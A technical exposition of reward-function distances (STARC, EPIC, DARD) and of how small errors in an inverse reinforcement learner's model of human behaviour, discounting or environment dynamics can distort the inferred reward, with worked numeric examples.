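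The second step is to *normalise*, dividing each canonical reward by its length to remove differences of scale. The true reward becomes (0.62, 0.15, −0.77). Candidate C, (7, 5, 1), has the canonical form (2.67, 0.67, −3.33), which is twice the true reward's canonical form, so it normalises to the same point. A reward function under which all policies are equally good has a canonical form of zero and is left at zero.

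The third step is to measure the distance between the two results. Skalse and Abate take half the L2 distance, so the distance ranges from 0 to 1. Candidate A has the standardised form (0.15, 0.62, −0.77) and is about 0.33 from the true reward. Candidate B is about 0.65 from it, and candidate C's distance is 0.

A distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and a distance of 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that treats all policies as equal is 0.5 from any reward that does not. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, because their standardised forms are at right angles. (Skalse and Abate give a figure of about 0.5 for this case, but it does not follow from their formula.)

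### What a small distance guarantees

Skalse and colleagues ask two things of a distance d. It is *sound* if there is a constant U such that, for every pair of rewards,

worst-case regret ≤ U × d

It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that

worst-case regret ≥ L × d

and if d is 0 whenever each of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. "Sound" describes the distance here, not an inferred reward. With a sound distance, two rewards that are close together are safe to exchange. With a complete one, two rewards that are far apart really can lead to losses. Skalse and colleagues proved that every STARC distance is both.

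To prove the upper bound, suppose the standardised true and inferred rewards differ by at most δ on any step. Any policy's returns under the two rewards then differ by at most u = δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ / (1 − γ). If π₂ has at least as high an inferred return as π₁, its true return can be at most 2u lower than π₁'s, because the inferred return may be u too high for π₂ and u too low for π₁. The rest of the proof converts this loss into a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

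The proof of the lower bound again uses the number of times a policy takes each action in each state. If the inferred and true rewards rank policies differently, their returns increase in different directions in the space of these counts, so some pair of policies has equal returns under the inferred reward but different returns under the true reward. The largest possible difference grows as the angle between the two directions widens, up to a right angle.

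The two bounds also show that any two distances that are both sound and complete must agree up to constants. If the first has a lower constant L₁ and the second an upper constant U₂, then

L₁ × d₁ ≤ worst-case regret ≤ U₂ × d₂

so d₁ is at most U₂ / L₁ times d₂. Swapping the two distances gives a bound in the other direction. When one distance shrinks to zero, so does the other. Skalse and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect to improve much on STARC. That is true of the guarantee itself, but it leaves a lot of room for one distance to be more informative than another, because the constants can be large.

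### Where two kinds of regret disagree

The three candidates show that a reward can do well by one measure of regret and badly by another.

| Candidate | STARC distance | Normalised regret after full optimisation | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: (2, 3, 0) | 0.33 | 1/3 | 5/9 |
| B: (3, 0, 2) | 0.65 | 0 | 8/9 |
| C: (7, 5, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who optimises A takes the second option and gets 2 instead of 3. The gap between the best and worst options is 3, so the normalised regret is 1/3. The worst case is a switch between two policies that A scores equally. Under A, always taking the first option scores 2, and so does taking the second option two-thirds of the time and the third option otherwise. Switching from the first policy to the second lowers the true return from 3 to 4/3, a loss of 5/9 of the gap.

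Someone who optimises B takes the first option and loses nothing. But suppose they take the first option two times in three and the second option otherwise. That policy scores 2 under B, the same as always taking the third option. Switching to the third option therefore leaves the score under B unchanged, but it lowers the true return from 8/3 to 0, which is 8/9 of the gap.

So B is the better reward for choosing the top option, while A is better for judging arbitrary proposals. The STARC distance ranks A above B because its bounds concern worst-case regret. The upper bound also limits the loss after full optimisation, but the lower bound doesn't apply there, as B shows.

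The worst cases in the table involve policies that mix options at random. For anyone who compares only the three unmixed options, the largest possible loss is 1/3 for A and 2/3 for B. A and B rank in the same order as in the table, but the table's worst-case figures are too high for such a person.

### EPIC, a distance for every environment

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They wanted to compare rewards without training a policy, since the training algorithm may be what caused a bad result. They also wanted the comparison to hold outside the environment where the reward was learned. Their example is almost the same as candidate B. A user ranks three outcomes, and the learner gets the top one right but swaps the other two. The agent behaves perfectly until the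 top outcome is no longer available, and then it chooses the worst one. With candidate A, the agent would have chosen the better of the remaining two.

EPIC therefore does not use the transition probabilities when it canonicalises a reward. It computes

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γ R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γ R(S, A, S') ]

with S, A and S' drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of state s by 1, the reward for any step out of s falls by 1. The average reward for leaving s falls by 1 too, and since the formula subtracts this average, the change cancels. The other two terms do the same for the potential of s' and for constants. The last step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a chosen "coverage" distribution of steps, and the distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2). In a problem with a single state and equal weight on each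 option, this gives the same distances as STARC: 0.33 for A, 0.65 for B and 0 for C.

In larger problems, the independent draws include steps that cannot happen, such as walking from home and arriving at the bridge. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose, because they may be possible in another environment.

They proved an upper bound on the regret, in absolute units, of following the best policy for R₂ when R₁ is the true reward:

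regret ≤ 16 K ‖R₁‖ / (1 − γ) × EPIC distance

Here ‖R₁‖ is the length of the true reward, and K is a number large enough that K times the coverage probability of any step is at least the probability that either optimal policy takes that step at any given time. The bound holds for any transition probabilities, but if the coverage distribution gives equal weight to every step, K can be as high as |S|² × |A|. With 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95, the factor in front of ‖R₁‖ can then reach 1.3 million.

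Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance between reward functions can give a lower bound on regret that holds in every environment. For example, if rewards depend only on the state and actions don't affect which state comes next, regret is zero whatever the rewards are.

Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, later extended the upper bound to any pair of policies. But they argued that the loss should be compared with how much anyone could gain or lose, not with the length of the reward function, as the bound does. S'-redistribution can make that length as large as one likes without changing the possible gain or loss. For example, the commuter's reward and its exact opposite rank all policies in opposite orders. They still do if both add 100 to every bus ride from home that gets through and subtract 300 from every one that stops at the bridge, because these changes average out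 to zero. But the large shared part now dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance between the two rewards is close to 0, and EPIC is therefore not sound.

Equivalent rewards can also be far apart in EPIC distance. Two copies of the commuter's original reward, one with these additions and one with their negatives, rank all policies identically, but their EPIC distance is close to 1. For this reason, Skalse and Abate rejected EPIC as a way to study misspecification. By the EPIC distance, even a Boltzmann-rational learner with a correct model could infer a reward that is almost as wrong as possible.

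One can defend EPIC here, because the additions are harmless only while the bus gets through three times in four. They would matter if the service changed, so a distance that has to hold in every environment should take them into account. But Skalse and colleagues also found two rewards that rank policies identically in *every* environment and still have a positive EPIC distance. Both reward only one action in one state. The first gives 1 if the person stays in that state and a small amount ε if they move to a certain other state, and the second swaps these two values. Under either reward, taking that action more often can only help.

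### DARD, a distance for possible steps

Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, had a more practical objection to EPIC. A neural network that has learned a reward from real data has never seen an impossible step. Ask it to score a home robot that teleports across the room, and the answer will be more or less arbitrary. Their alternative is DARD, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance. Its formula looks like EPIC's, but it draws next states from a model of the environment:

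C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[ γ R(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γ R(S', A, S'') ]

Here S' follows from taking action A in s, and S'' follows from taking A in s'. The last step uses the same correlation as EPIC.

They tested both distances in a simulation where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting bouncing balls. One network had learned the shaped true reward so well that a policy trained on it scored 12.0, the same as a policy trained on the shaped reward itself. On steps from random actions, the EPIC distance between this network and the true reward was 0.69, about as large as for an unrelated reward. The DARD distance was 0.03. In a second simulation, with a robot arm, a reward learned from preferences produced a much worse policy than one learned by direct imitation of the true reward (a score of 33 against 82). The EPIC distance was slightly smaller for the worse reward, at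 0.165 against 0.182. The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 against 0.050, but such a small difference gives little indication of how far apart the scores were.

DARD works only if the environment will stay roughly the same, and Wulfe and colleagues report that it does poorly when all nearby steps have similar rewards. For example, if a robot moves a millimetre at a time and is rewarded for being close to its goal, the real differences in reward between steps are so small that noise in the learned reward can obscure them.

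Skalse and colleagues also object to DARD on theoretical grounds. Its canonical form is not, in general, a shaped version of the original reward, so it may rank policies differently. DARD also does not fully exclude impossible steps, because its last term uses the reward for a step from S' to S'', although S'' is a state that follows s'. In their counterexample, three states follow each other in a cycle whatever action is taken, and two rewards differ only on impossible steps. All policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive, so DARD is not complete. They left open whether it is sound. The bus rides with 100 and −300 show that it is not, because DARD does not remove these additions either. Skalse and Abate later stated that DARD is neither sound nor complete.

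### How well the distances predict regret

To compare the distances in practice, Skalse and colleagues generated 192 random environments with 32 states, four actions and γ = 0.95. In each one they drew 16 pairs of random rewards. Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so they also moved from the first reward in each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with each step. For each of the resulting 49,152 comparisons, they calculated the normalised regret after full optimisation, averaged over the two possible assignments of the true and inferred reward. They then calculated how closely each of 223 measures correlated with this regret.

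The table shows some of the results. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences instead of their squares.

| Canonicalisation | Correlation with regret, using L2 for length and distance | Correlation with regret, using L1 for both |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 |
| VAL (a STARC distance) | 0.856 | 0.873 |

VAL did better than EPIC's canonicalisation in 40 of the 42 combinations of length and distance. The choice of length and distance also mattered a lot, and one combination reduced EPIC's correlation to 0.052. The best measure, with a correlation of 0.876, removed shaping but not S'-redistribution, so it was not strictly a STARC distance. It instead weighted each step by its probability, which gives impossible steps no weight.

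These results support STARC, but the test favoured it. Random rewards assign an unrelated number to every possible outcome of every action, so S'-redistribution accounts for much of the difference between them. Removing S'-redistribution would probably help less in tasks where the reward depends mostly on the action. The experiment also measured regret after full optimisation, not the worst-case regret in the theorems.

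In large environments, the distance also has to be estimated from samples, and the estimates can be far off. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself, on a scale from 0 to 2. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimate was 1.26 for a reward with a second, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the true reward. These estimates rank the rewards correctly, but the numbers themselves are inaccurate, probably because the calculation adds up absolute values, so errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. Applying the regret bound to such an estimate would make even a perfect reward look bad.

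*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for EPIC. It compares four methods that redesign a reward function over several rounds, and uses EPIC to measure how far each round's best reward is from the benchmark's reward. The correlation across tasks between this distance and the rank of the benchmark score was −0.08 on one set of simulated robot tasks and +0.08 on another. This suggests that EPIC is a poor guide to which reward will train best, but it does not contradict the regret bounds. A reward far from the benchmark's can still train good policies because it is easy to learn from, and the study sampled only steps that a competent policy takes.

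All these comparisons require the true reward or a substitute for it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances for datasets that contain true rewards, because they don't require training a policy. If the true reward is hard to consult, Gleave and colleagues suggest building a substitute once and comparing other rewards with that. If the substitute is within ε of the true reward, any other reward's distance to the true reward is at most ε more than its distance to the substitute.

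### How large the constants can be

The theorems about STARC prove only that U and L exist. Both depend on the environment, and one can calculate them for small problems. For three options in a single state, the worst-case regret is between 1 and 2.31 times the STARC distance. A distance of 0.01 therefore guarantees that no move that looks acceptable loses more than 2.31 per cent of the gap.

Rare events can make the constants far worse. Suppose a commuter chooses between two routes each morning. The right route is worth 1 point more than the wrong one on an ordinary day, and 1,000 points more on the one day in 1,000 when the river floods. A learner infers the reward correctly for flood days but prefers the wrong route on ordinary days. The STARC distance is only 0.001, because the flood accounts for almost the whole length of the reward function. But someone who follows the inferred reward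 takes the wrong route every ordinary day and loses about half of the possible gain. In this environment, U has to be at least about 500.

Now suppose that the right route is worth 1 point more every day, flood or not, and that the learner gets only the floods wrong. The distance is 0.71, the same as between two unrelated rewards, but the worst-case regret is 0.002, so L can be no more than 0.003. In this environment, a reward at a distance of 0.001 may be much more harmful than one at 0.71, because regret, unlike the STARC distance, depends on how often the river floods.

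A different STARC distance avoids the first problem. Skalse and colleagues show that it is valid to divide each canonical reward by the gap between its best and worst returns instead of by its L2 length. If the distance then measures the largest difference between the scaled rewards on any single step, U is at most 2 / (1 − γ), or 20 for γ = 0.9. The learner that gets the ordinary days wrong is then at a distance of 0.5 instead of 0.001. However, these distances can exceed 1, and computing them requires finding the best and worst policies for both rewards, which using a distance was supposed to avoid.

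## Why small model errors can reverse the inferred reward

Skalse and Abate proved in 2024 that an error in the discount rate or the transition probabilities, however small, can make the inferred reward rank policies in almost the opposite order to the true reward. Small differences in the behaviour itself can have the same effect. Skalse and Abate had expected a slightly wrong model to lead to a slightly wrong reward, which can be checked using a distance between rewards.

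### What ε-robustness requires

A model f is *ε-robust* to misspecification with g if the inferred reward is always within ε of the true reward when the data come from g. The other conditions are the same as in the version with classes, except that a learner whose model is correct only has to get within ε of the true reward.

With the STARC distance and ε = 0, this is the test of policy order again.

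The lemma about harmless errors carries over too. Suppose that rewards with the same output under f are always at distance 0, as they are for the Boltzmann-rational and maximal causal entropy models. Then f is ε-robust to g exactly when f ≠ g and

g(R) = f(t(R)), with d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε, for every reward R

The only change is that t may now move a reward by up to ε, whereas before it had to keep the reward in its class. The proof needs one new step. If the learner infers R₁ when the true reward is R₂, then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ is at distance 0 from t(R₂). Since t(R₂) is within ε of R₂, R₁ is also within ε of R₂ by the triangle inequality.

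Skalse and Abate also worked out which transformations t qualify when ε is below 0.5. Besides shaping, redistribution and scaling, t may move a reward by at most

sin(2 arcsin ε) × (length of the reward's canonical form)

which is roughly 2ε times that length when ε is small. (Their first version of the formula had ε/2 in place of ε, which does not fit a distance that already includes a factor of one half.) The canonical form of (3, 2, 0) has a length of 2.16, so for ε = 0.1 the limit is 0.43. For someone with rewards of (0.03, 0.02, 0), it is only 0.0043. The less a person cares about the choice, the less error the model can tolerate.

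The optimality model meets the condition about correct models only if ε is large. With three options, the rewards (3, 2.99, 0) and (3, 0, 2.99) both make the first option the only optimal one, but they are almost 0.87 apart. If ε is smaller than that distance, the optimality model is not ε-robust to anything.

### Slightly different behaviour

One natural way to define a small model error is to compare policies. A model g is a *δ-perturbation* of f if g differs from f but, for every reward, the two models produce policies within δ of each other. This definition covers any habit or quirk that changes behaviour only a little. It is also relevant to sampling error, because a learner that has watched someone a limited number of times knows their policy only approximately.

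Skalse and Abate proved that f is ε-robust to all δ-perturbations that f can explain exactly when rewards more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart under f. This condition is sufficient because if f(R_h) = g(R*), where g is a δ-perturbation of f, then f(R_h) is within δ of f(R*), so R_h must be within ε of R*. It is necessary because if f gives two rewards more than ε apart policies within δ of each other, we can let g swap those two policies and otherwise agree with f. Then g is a δ-perturbation of f, and the learner mistakes each of the two rewards for the other.

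No continuous observation model meets this requirement for any ε below 1 and any positive δ, because a person may be almost indifferent between two options. Suppose the options have rewards of 0.01 and 0. At β = 1, the person takes the first option 50.25 per cent of the time. If a slight habit lowers this to 49.75 per cent, a Boltzmann-rational learner infers that the second option is better by 0.01. The STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards is then 1, the largest possible. Any weaker habit can reverse a small enough difference in reward. Even without the habit, the learner would need to see about 160,000 choices to tell 50.25 per cent from 50 per cent with reasonable confidence.

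Skalse and Abate showed that ruling out tiny rewards, for example by requiring every reward function to have an L2 length of 1, doesn't solve the problem, because potential shaping can supply the length. The rewards (0.712, 0.702) and (0.702, 0.712) both have a length of 1, but in each the two options still differ by only 0.01. The first option is again chosen 50.25 per cent of the time under the first reward and 49.75 per cent under the second.

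Bounding the size of a reward's canonical form, the part that affects decisions, does guarantee robustness to small enough perturbations. The following argument is not Skalse and Abate's. Suppose that all permitted rewards have canonical forms with lengths between 1 and 10, and that f is the Boltzmann-rational or maximal causal entropy model. The pairs of such canonical forms that are at least ε apart in STARC distance form a compact (closed and bounded) set. The two rewards in each pair produce different policies, because f produces the same policy only for rewards with the same canonical form. The size of the difference between the policies varies continuously from pair to pair, so it has a minimum on this compact set, and that minimum is positive. Therefore f is ε-robust to δ-perturbations for every δ below the minimum.

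For example, if one of two options is always better by at least 1, then at β = 1 the person takes the better one at least 73 per cent of the time. A habit would have to lower that rate by at least 46 percentage points before the learner inferred the opposite preference. With more than two options, the upper limit on the length also matters. People with rewards of (50, 25, 0) and (50, 0, 25) both take the first option almost every time, so a tiny change in behaviour can make one look like the other.

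How bad the original error is depends on whether we measure normalised or absolute regret. The nearly indifferent person who ends up with the wrong option loses everything they could have gained, so the normalised regret is 1. The absolute regret is only 0.01, which is negligible if a point is worth a penny. But we can only know the loss is small if we know β. Someone with rewards of 10 and 0 and a β of 0.001 also takes the first option 50.25 per cent of the time, and for them the same mistake gives an absolute regret of 10.

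### A slightly wrong discount rate

The second kind of error can reverse a preference even when the learner sees the person's policy perfectly. Suppose someone at s₀ can go straight to s₂ for a reward of c, or go through s₁ for a reward of a followed by a reward of b. One can think of s₂ as a job and s₁ as a training course on the way to it. The advantage of the detour is

a + γb − c

The true rewards are a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.8, and the person's discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is better by 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. A learner that models the person as Boltzmann-rational can infer this advantage from how often the person takes the detour.

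Suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of 0.95 and must find rewards that give the detour an advantage of 0.1 at that rate. One possibility is a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0.85, which is nearly right. Another is a = −9.4, b = 10 and c = 0, since −9.4 + 9.5 = 0.1. But at the person's real discount rate, the second set gives −9.4 + 9 = −0.4, so the direct route is better by 0.4. Whether to take the detour is the only decision in this environment, so this inferred reward ranks all policies in the opposite order.

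The two candidate reward functions differ only by potential shaping with a discount factor of 0.95. The second makes the start of the course less pleasant and the end more pleasant, and at 0.95 these two changes cancel out. At 0.90 the later reward counts for less, so they no longer cancel.

A smaller error in the discount rate can do the same damage if the learner moves more reward from the first step to the second:

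| Assumed discount rate | a | b | c | Advantage of the detour at the assumed rate | Advantage at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −9.4 | 10 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.91 | −45.4 | 50 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0.901 | −450.4 | 500 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.4 |

If the error shrinks by some factor, b must grow by the same factor for the inferred reward to reverse. Without a limit on b, any error, however small, can therefore reverse the inferred reward.

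Someone who also plans with a discount rate of 0.95 will not notice the problem, because the inferred reward then correctly favours the detour. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this holds as long as the environment stays the same, because the best action at the assumed discount rate is always the one the person takes most often.

But there may be good reasons, unrelated to the learner's mistake, to plan at 0.95. A pensions adviser, for instance, might want to pursue a client's goals more patiently than the client would. Suppose the client's true rewards are a = −9.2, b = 10 and c = 0. At 0.90, the client prefers the direct route by 0.2. A learner that assumes 0.95 infers that the direct route is better by 0.2 at that rate, whichever feasible reward it picks. But at 0.95 the detour is better by 0.3 under the client's true rewards, so planning at the assumed rate exposes this error, although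 it hides others.

Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this for every model that potential shaping does not affect, including all three standard ones, and for every environment in which actions influence what happens next. If the learner's discount rate differs at all from the person's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, whichever discount rate one uses to compare the rewards.

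The threshold of 0.5 comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose two people with opposite rewards, at a distance of 1, behave identically. The learner infers the same reward for both, and that reward must be at least 0.5 from one of their true rewards. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.5 is very weak, because a learner could do so by ignoring the data and always inferring a reward of zero everywhere, which is never more than 0.5 from the truth.

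The condition that the discount rate be exactly right is hard to meet. Estimates of how much people discount vary widely, and Skalse and Abate point out that reinforcement learning researchers usually choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

### People whose discounting is not exponential

No value of γ is right for someone who discounts hyperbolically. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) studied what behaviour can reveal about such a person. In their example, someone decides whether to buy a gym membership (a reward of −1) and then whether to exercise (−16), which brings benefits afterwards (30). Going home is worth 0 at either point. A reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + t) of its value.

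Before buying the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it is better than going home. After buying it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. Only exponential discounting never produces this kind of reversal.

This makes it unclear what acting optimally would mean for the person. Skalse and Abate give three definitions. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naïve* person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees this and never buys it. Each definition has a noisy version modelled on Boltzmann rationality.

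For all three, Skalse and Abate proved that behaviour does not reveal enough to find the best policy under exponential discounting, even if the learner's model is exactly right. The result covers tasks that end within a fixed number of steps and in which the person's actions can affect the next state. For every true reward, another reward explains the behaviour equally well but has different optimal policies at the discount rate γ. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to a reward one step away, which is 0.5 in the gym example.

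In the gym example, a sophisticated person could instead have a reward of −1 for exercising and 0 for its benefits. After buying the membership, exercising would still be worth −1 to them, so they would behave exactly like the original person. But at a steady discount rate of 0.9, the original person should buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9 in total, while the second person should stay at home. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person keeps putting off something good for them or gets nothing out of exercise.

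Skalse and Abate left the effects of a wrong discount function for future work, but one effect is already clear. Since these two people produce the same data, a learner that assumes exponential discounting will infer the same reward for both, and its advice will be wrong for at least one of them.

### Slightly wrong transition probabilities

The third kind of error is in what the learner believes about the environment. Suppose an action has two possible outcomes, with rewards of +10 and −10. The average reward is 0 at even odds, but −2 if the good outcome happens only 40 per cent of the time.

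Now suppose the real odds are 40 to 60, but the person does not mind which outcome occurs, so both have a reward of 0. The alternative is a safe option with a reward of −1, so the person usually takes the gamble. A learner that assumes even odds can explain this with rewards of +10 and −10 for the outcomes and −1 for the safe option. At the real odds, those rewards make the gamble worth −2, so the safe option looks better. If the real odds were 49 to 51, rewards of +100 and −100 would also make the gamble worth −2.

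This time the cause is S'-redistribution, which cancels out only under the transition probabilities that the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate proved that if these differ from the real ones, even for a single action in a single state, any model unaffected by S'-redistribution is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. All three standard models are unaffected by S'-redistribution. As with the discount rate, the result holds whichever set of probabilities one uses to compare the rewards.

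Their more intuitive example is a person walking on a grid whose edges wrap round, so that someone who leaves on one side comes back on the other. On dry ground, each step goes where the person intends. On slippery ground, a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and steps in other directions slip in the same way. The following two rewards, which depend only on the direction of movement, fit the example:

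| Actual movement | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On slippery ground, trying to go right is worth 1 on average under either reward, since (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Trying to go left is worth −1, and trying to go up or down is worth 0. The two rewards are therefore indistinguishable there, although they are exact opposites on dry ground.

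Suppose a learner watches someone with the first reward move on dry ground but believes the ground is slippery. It sees them mostly walk right, which the second reward explains perfectly. But someone following the second reward on dry ground would walk left. If the learner believed that only one step in a hundred slipped, the second reward would need values of 199 and −199 for the diagonal movements.

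### Whether the worst case is realistic

Hardly anyone has a reward of −450.4 for starting a training course and 500 for finishing it, but the theorems concern guarantees, and a single pair of badly matched rewards breaks a guarantee even if the learner would do well in nearly every other case. One might hope to exclude the bad pairs with an assumption about the person, or to rely on the learner's *inductive bias* (its tendency to select some of the feasible rewards over others).

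Skalse and Abate doubt that assumptions about the true reward or an inductive bias would change much for errors in the discount rate or the transition probabilities. Assumptions about the true reward are not enough on their own, because every feasible set contains rewards that are almost opposite when judged at another discount rate or under other transition probabilities. An inductive bias is not enough either. If a feasible set contains two rewards at a distance of 1, any reward the learner picks is at least 0.5 from one of them, and that one may be the true reward.

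The argument about inductive bias is weaker than it seems, however. It includes cases in which the learner's model is right about the person, but someone then judges the reward at a different discount rate or in a different environment. If the aim is only to rank policies at the person's own discount rate and in their own environment, some learners avoid the problem completely. One of them uses the logarithmic reward, α log π(a | s), which explains any policy under the maximal causal entropy model. Its formula contains neither a discount rate nor transition probabilities, so errors in them cannot affect it. If the person really does maximise reward plus entropy, it also satisfies

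α log π(a | s) = E[ R*(s, a, S') + γ V_soft(S') ] − V_soft(s)

where V_soft is the person's soft value of a state, and γ and the probabilities are the real ones. The right-hand side is the true reward after potential shaping and S'-redistribution, so the logarithmic reward ranks all policies correctly. (This argument is not Skalse and Abate's either.) In the example of the detour, with α = 1, it gives −0.64 for starting the detour, 0 for finishing it and −0.74 for the direct route. The detour is better by 0.1 at any discount rate.

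This is a narrow exception to the pessimistic conclusion. The logarithmic reward works because it describes each choice separately and attributes none of it to future consequences. It therefore fails when the environment changes, as it did when every bus began to stop at the bridge.

Restricting both the true and the inferred reward can also help. Skalse and Abate note that if every permitted reward is nonzero for only one transition, no two of them differ by potential shaping, so the theorem about discount rates may not apply. Similarly, if rewards can depend only on the state and the action, no two of them differ by S'-redistribution alone, so a model may tolerate some error in the transition probabilities.

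For the standard models, the second restriction is less useful than it sounds, because a combination of shaping and redistribution can still satisfy it. Suppose the commuter's bus actually gets through 74 per cent of the time, but the learner assumes 75. The learner could infer a reward of 21.48 for any bus ride, wherever it ends, and −102 for walking from the bridge. At 75 per cent, this reward explains the commuter's behaviour exactly. At 74 per cent, the bus has a return of −2.39 under this reward and walking is better, although under the true reward the bus is better by about half a point.

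Correct information about the rewards can force the learner into an error that it could otherwise have avoided. Suppose the true rewards for the detour are a = −9.4, b = 10.56 and c = 0, which make the detour better than the direct route by 0.1 at the person's discount rate of 0.90. The learner already knows a and c and only has to infer b. If it assumes a discount rate of 0.95, it must infer that b is 10, which makes the direct route better by 0.4 at the true rate of 0.90. No inductive bias can prevent this error, because no other value of b fits. But the same knowledge limits the damage from a smaller mistake. If the learner assumes a rate of 0.901, it infers that b is 10.54, and the detour is still better by 0.09.

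## When reward error stays proportional to model error

In the detour example, a learner that knew two of the three rewards and assumed a discount rate of 0.901 instead of 0.90 inferred the third almost correctly. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for general conditions under which small model errors are this harmless, and found some under which the reward error is at most proportional to the model error.

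### Measuring the two errors

Hong and colleagues describe a reward function by a list of numbers θ, such as the values of a few goals. The true list is θ*, and the learner picks θ_h, the list that makes the observed actions most probable under its model. The reward error is the squared distance ‖θ_h − θ*‖². They prefer this to a measure of performance because people often infer a reward before anyone has specified the environments where they will use it, and some environments magnify even the smallest error in the reward.

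The model error is a KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which compares the person's real action probabilities p with the probabilities q that the model predicts from the true reward:

KL = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

If a commuter takes the bus on 78 of 100 mornings and the model predicts 75, the divergence is 0.0025. If the model predicts 50, the divergence is 0.17. The divergence is infinite if the model rules out something the person sometimes does, so the optimality model, which rules out suboptimal choices, rarely qualifies.

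The *worst-case* divergence is the largest value across all states and all θ. The *average* divergence uses only the true θ* and weights each state by how often the person visits it.

### A tiny bias in the wrong place

Their negative result uses the worst-case divergence. Suppose someone picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward is

a^θ × (1 − a)^(1 − θ)

Low numbers score best if θ is close to 0, and high numbers if θ is close to 1. A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 sees a single choice, 0.99, and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 have a quirk. They are about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick a number from an interval a trillionth wide around 0.99. They still do so only about six times in 10,000, so the divergence is only about 0.01. Yet for anyone who knows about the quirk, the best explanation of a 0.99 is that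 θ is close to 0. (In the original example the choice is exactly 1, but that has a reward of 0 for every θ below 1, so a slightly lower number works better.)

Hong and colleagues proved that a quirk like this is possible in any problem with continuous actions, whatever the data and the assumed model. They start from the learner's estimate θ_h and choose a θ* far from it. Then they change the behaviour of only the people with reward θ*, raising the probability density in a small interval around each observed action until that action is the most likely. Narrowing the intervals makes the divergence arbitrarily small. According to the theorem, the squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two permitted values of θ. That bound is too high if θ_h is in the middle of the range, but a squared error of about a quarter of the largest squared distance is always possible.

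The construction requires continuous actions, because a person choosing among three options picks the most likely one at least a third of the time. It also requires someone who is drawn to the exact numbers in the data but not to nearby ones. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right.

### The bound and what it requires

The positive theorem excludes such spikes by requiring both the person's policy and the assumed model to be *strongly log-concave* in θ. For some constant c > 0, every state s, every action a and every pair θ and θ' must satisfy

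log π(a | s; θ') ≤ log π(a | s; θ) + ∇ log π(a | s; θ) · (θ' − θ) − (c/2) ‖θ' − θ‖²

In words, if we plot the log-probability of an action against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least an amount set by c. As θ increases, the action may become more likely and then less likely, but once it has started to become less likely it can't recover. The theorem then gives

expected ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

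The proof is short if the learner has unlimited data. Let L(θ) be the average log-probability of the person's actions under the assumed model, and L_true their average log-probability under the person's real policy. Then

(c/2) ‖θ_h − θ*‖² ≤ L(θ_h) − L(θ*) ≤ L_true − L(θ*) = average KL divergence

The first step holds because L peaks at θ_h and curves downward on both sides. The second holds because no model can predict someone's actions better, on average, than their real probabilities do. This version uses only the log-concavity of the assumed model, which helps because researchers can examine their own model but not the person's real policy.

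The size of c matters. Suppose that someone chooses between two options, the first of which is better by θ, and that β = 1. Then 2/c is about 10 if θ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, about 44 if it can be from −3 to 3, and about 44,000 if it can be from −10 to 10. 2/c grows with the range because people with strong preferences choose the same option nearly every time, so their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is.

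For a single choice, the Boltzmann-rational model always meets the basic shape requirement when rewards are linear in θ. It can violate the requirement when the person plans ahead. Hong and colleagues give the example of a person in the middle of a 3 × 3 grid, for whom going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Going up is the best move if θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. As θ increases, the probability of going up therefore falls and then rises, and someone who sees only this move can't tell a θ of 1 from a θ of 9.

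Taken literally, the condition requires the curve for every action in every state to bend, and this fails even in the commute. At the bridge the commuter can only walk, so the probability of walking is 1 whatever the rewards are, and the curve is flat. But the short proof requires only the average L to bend.

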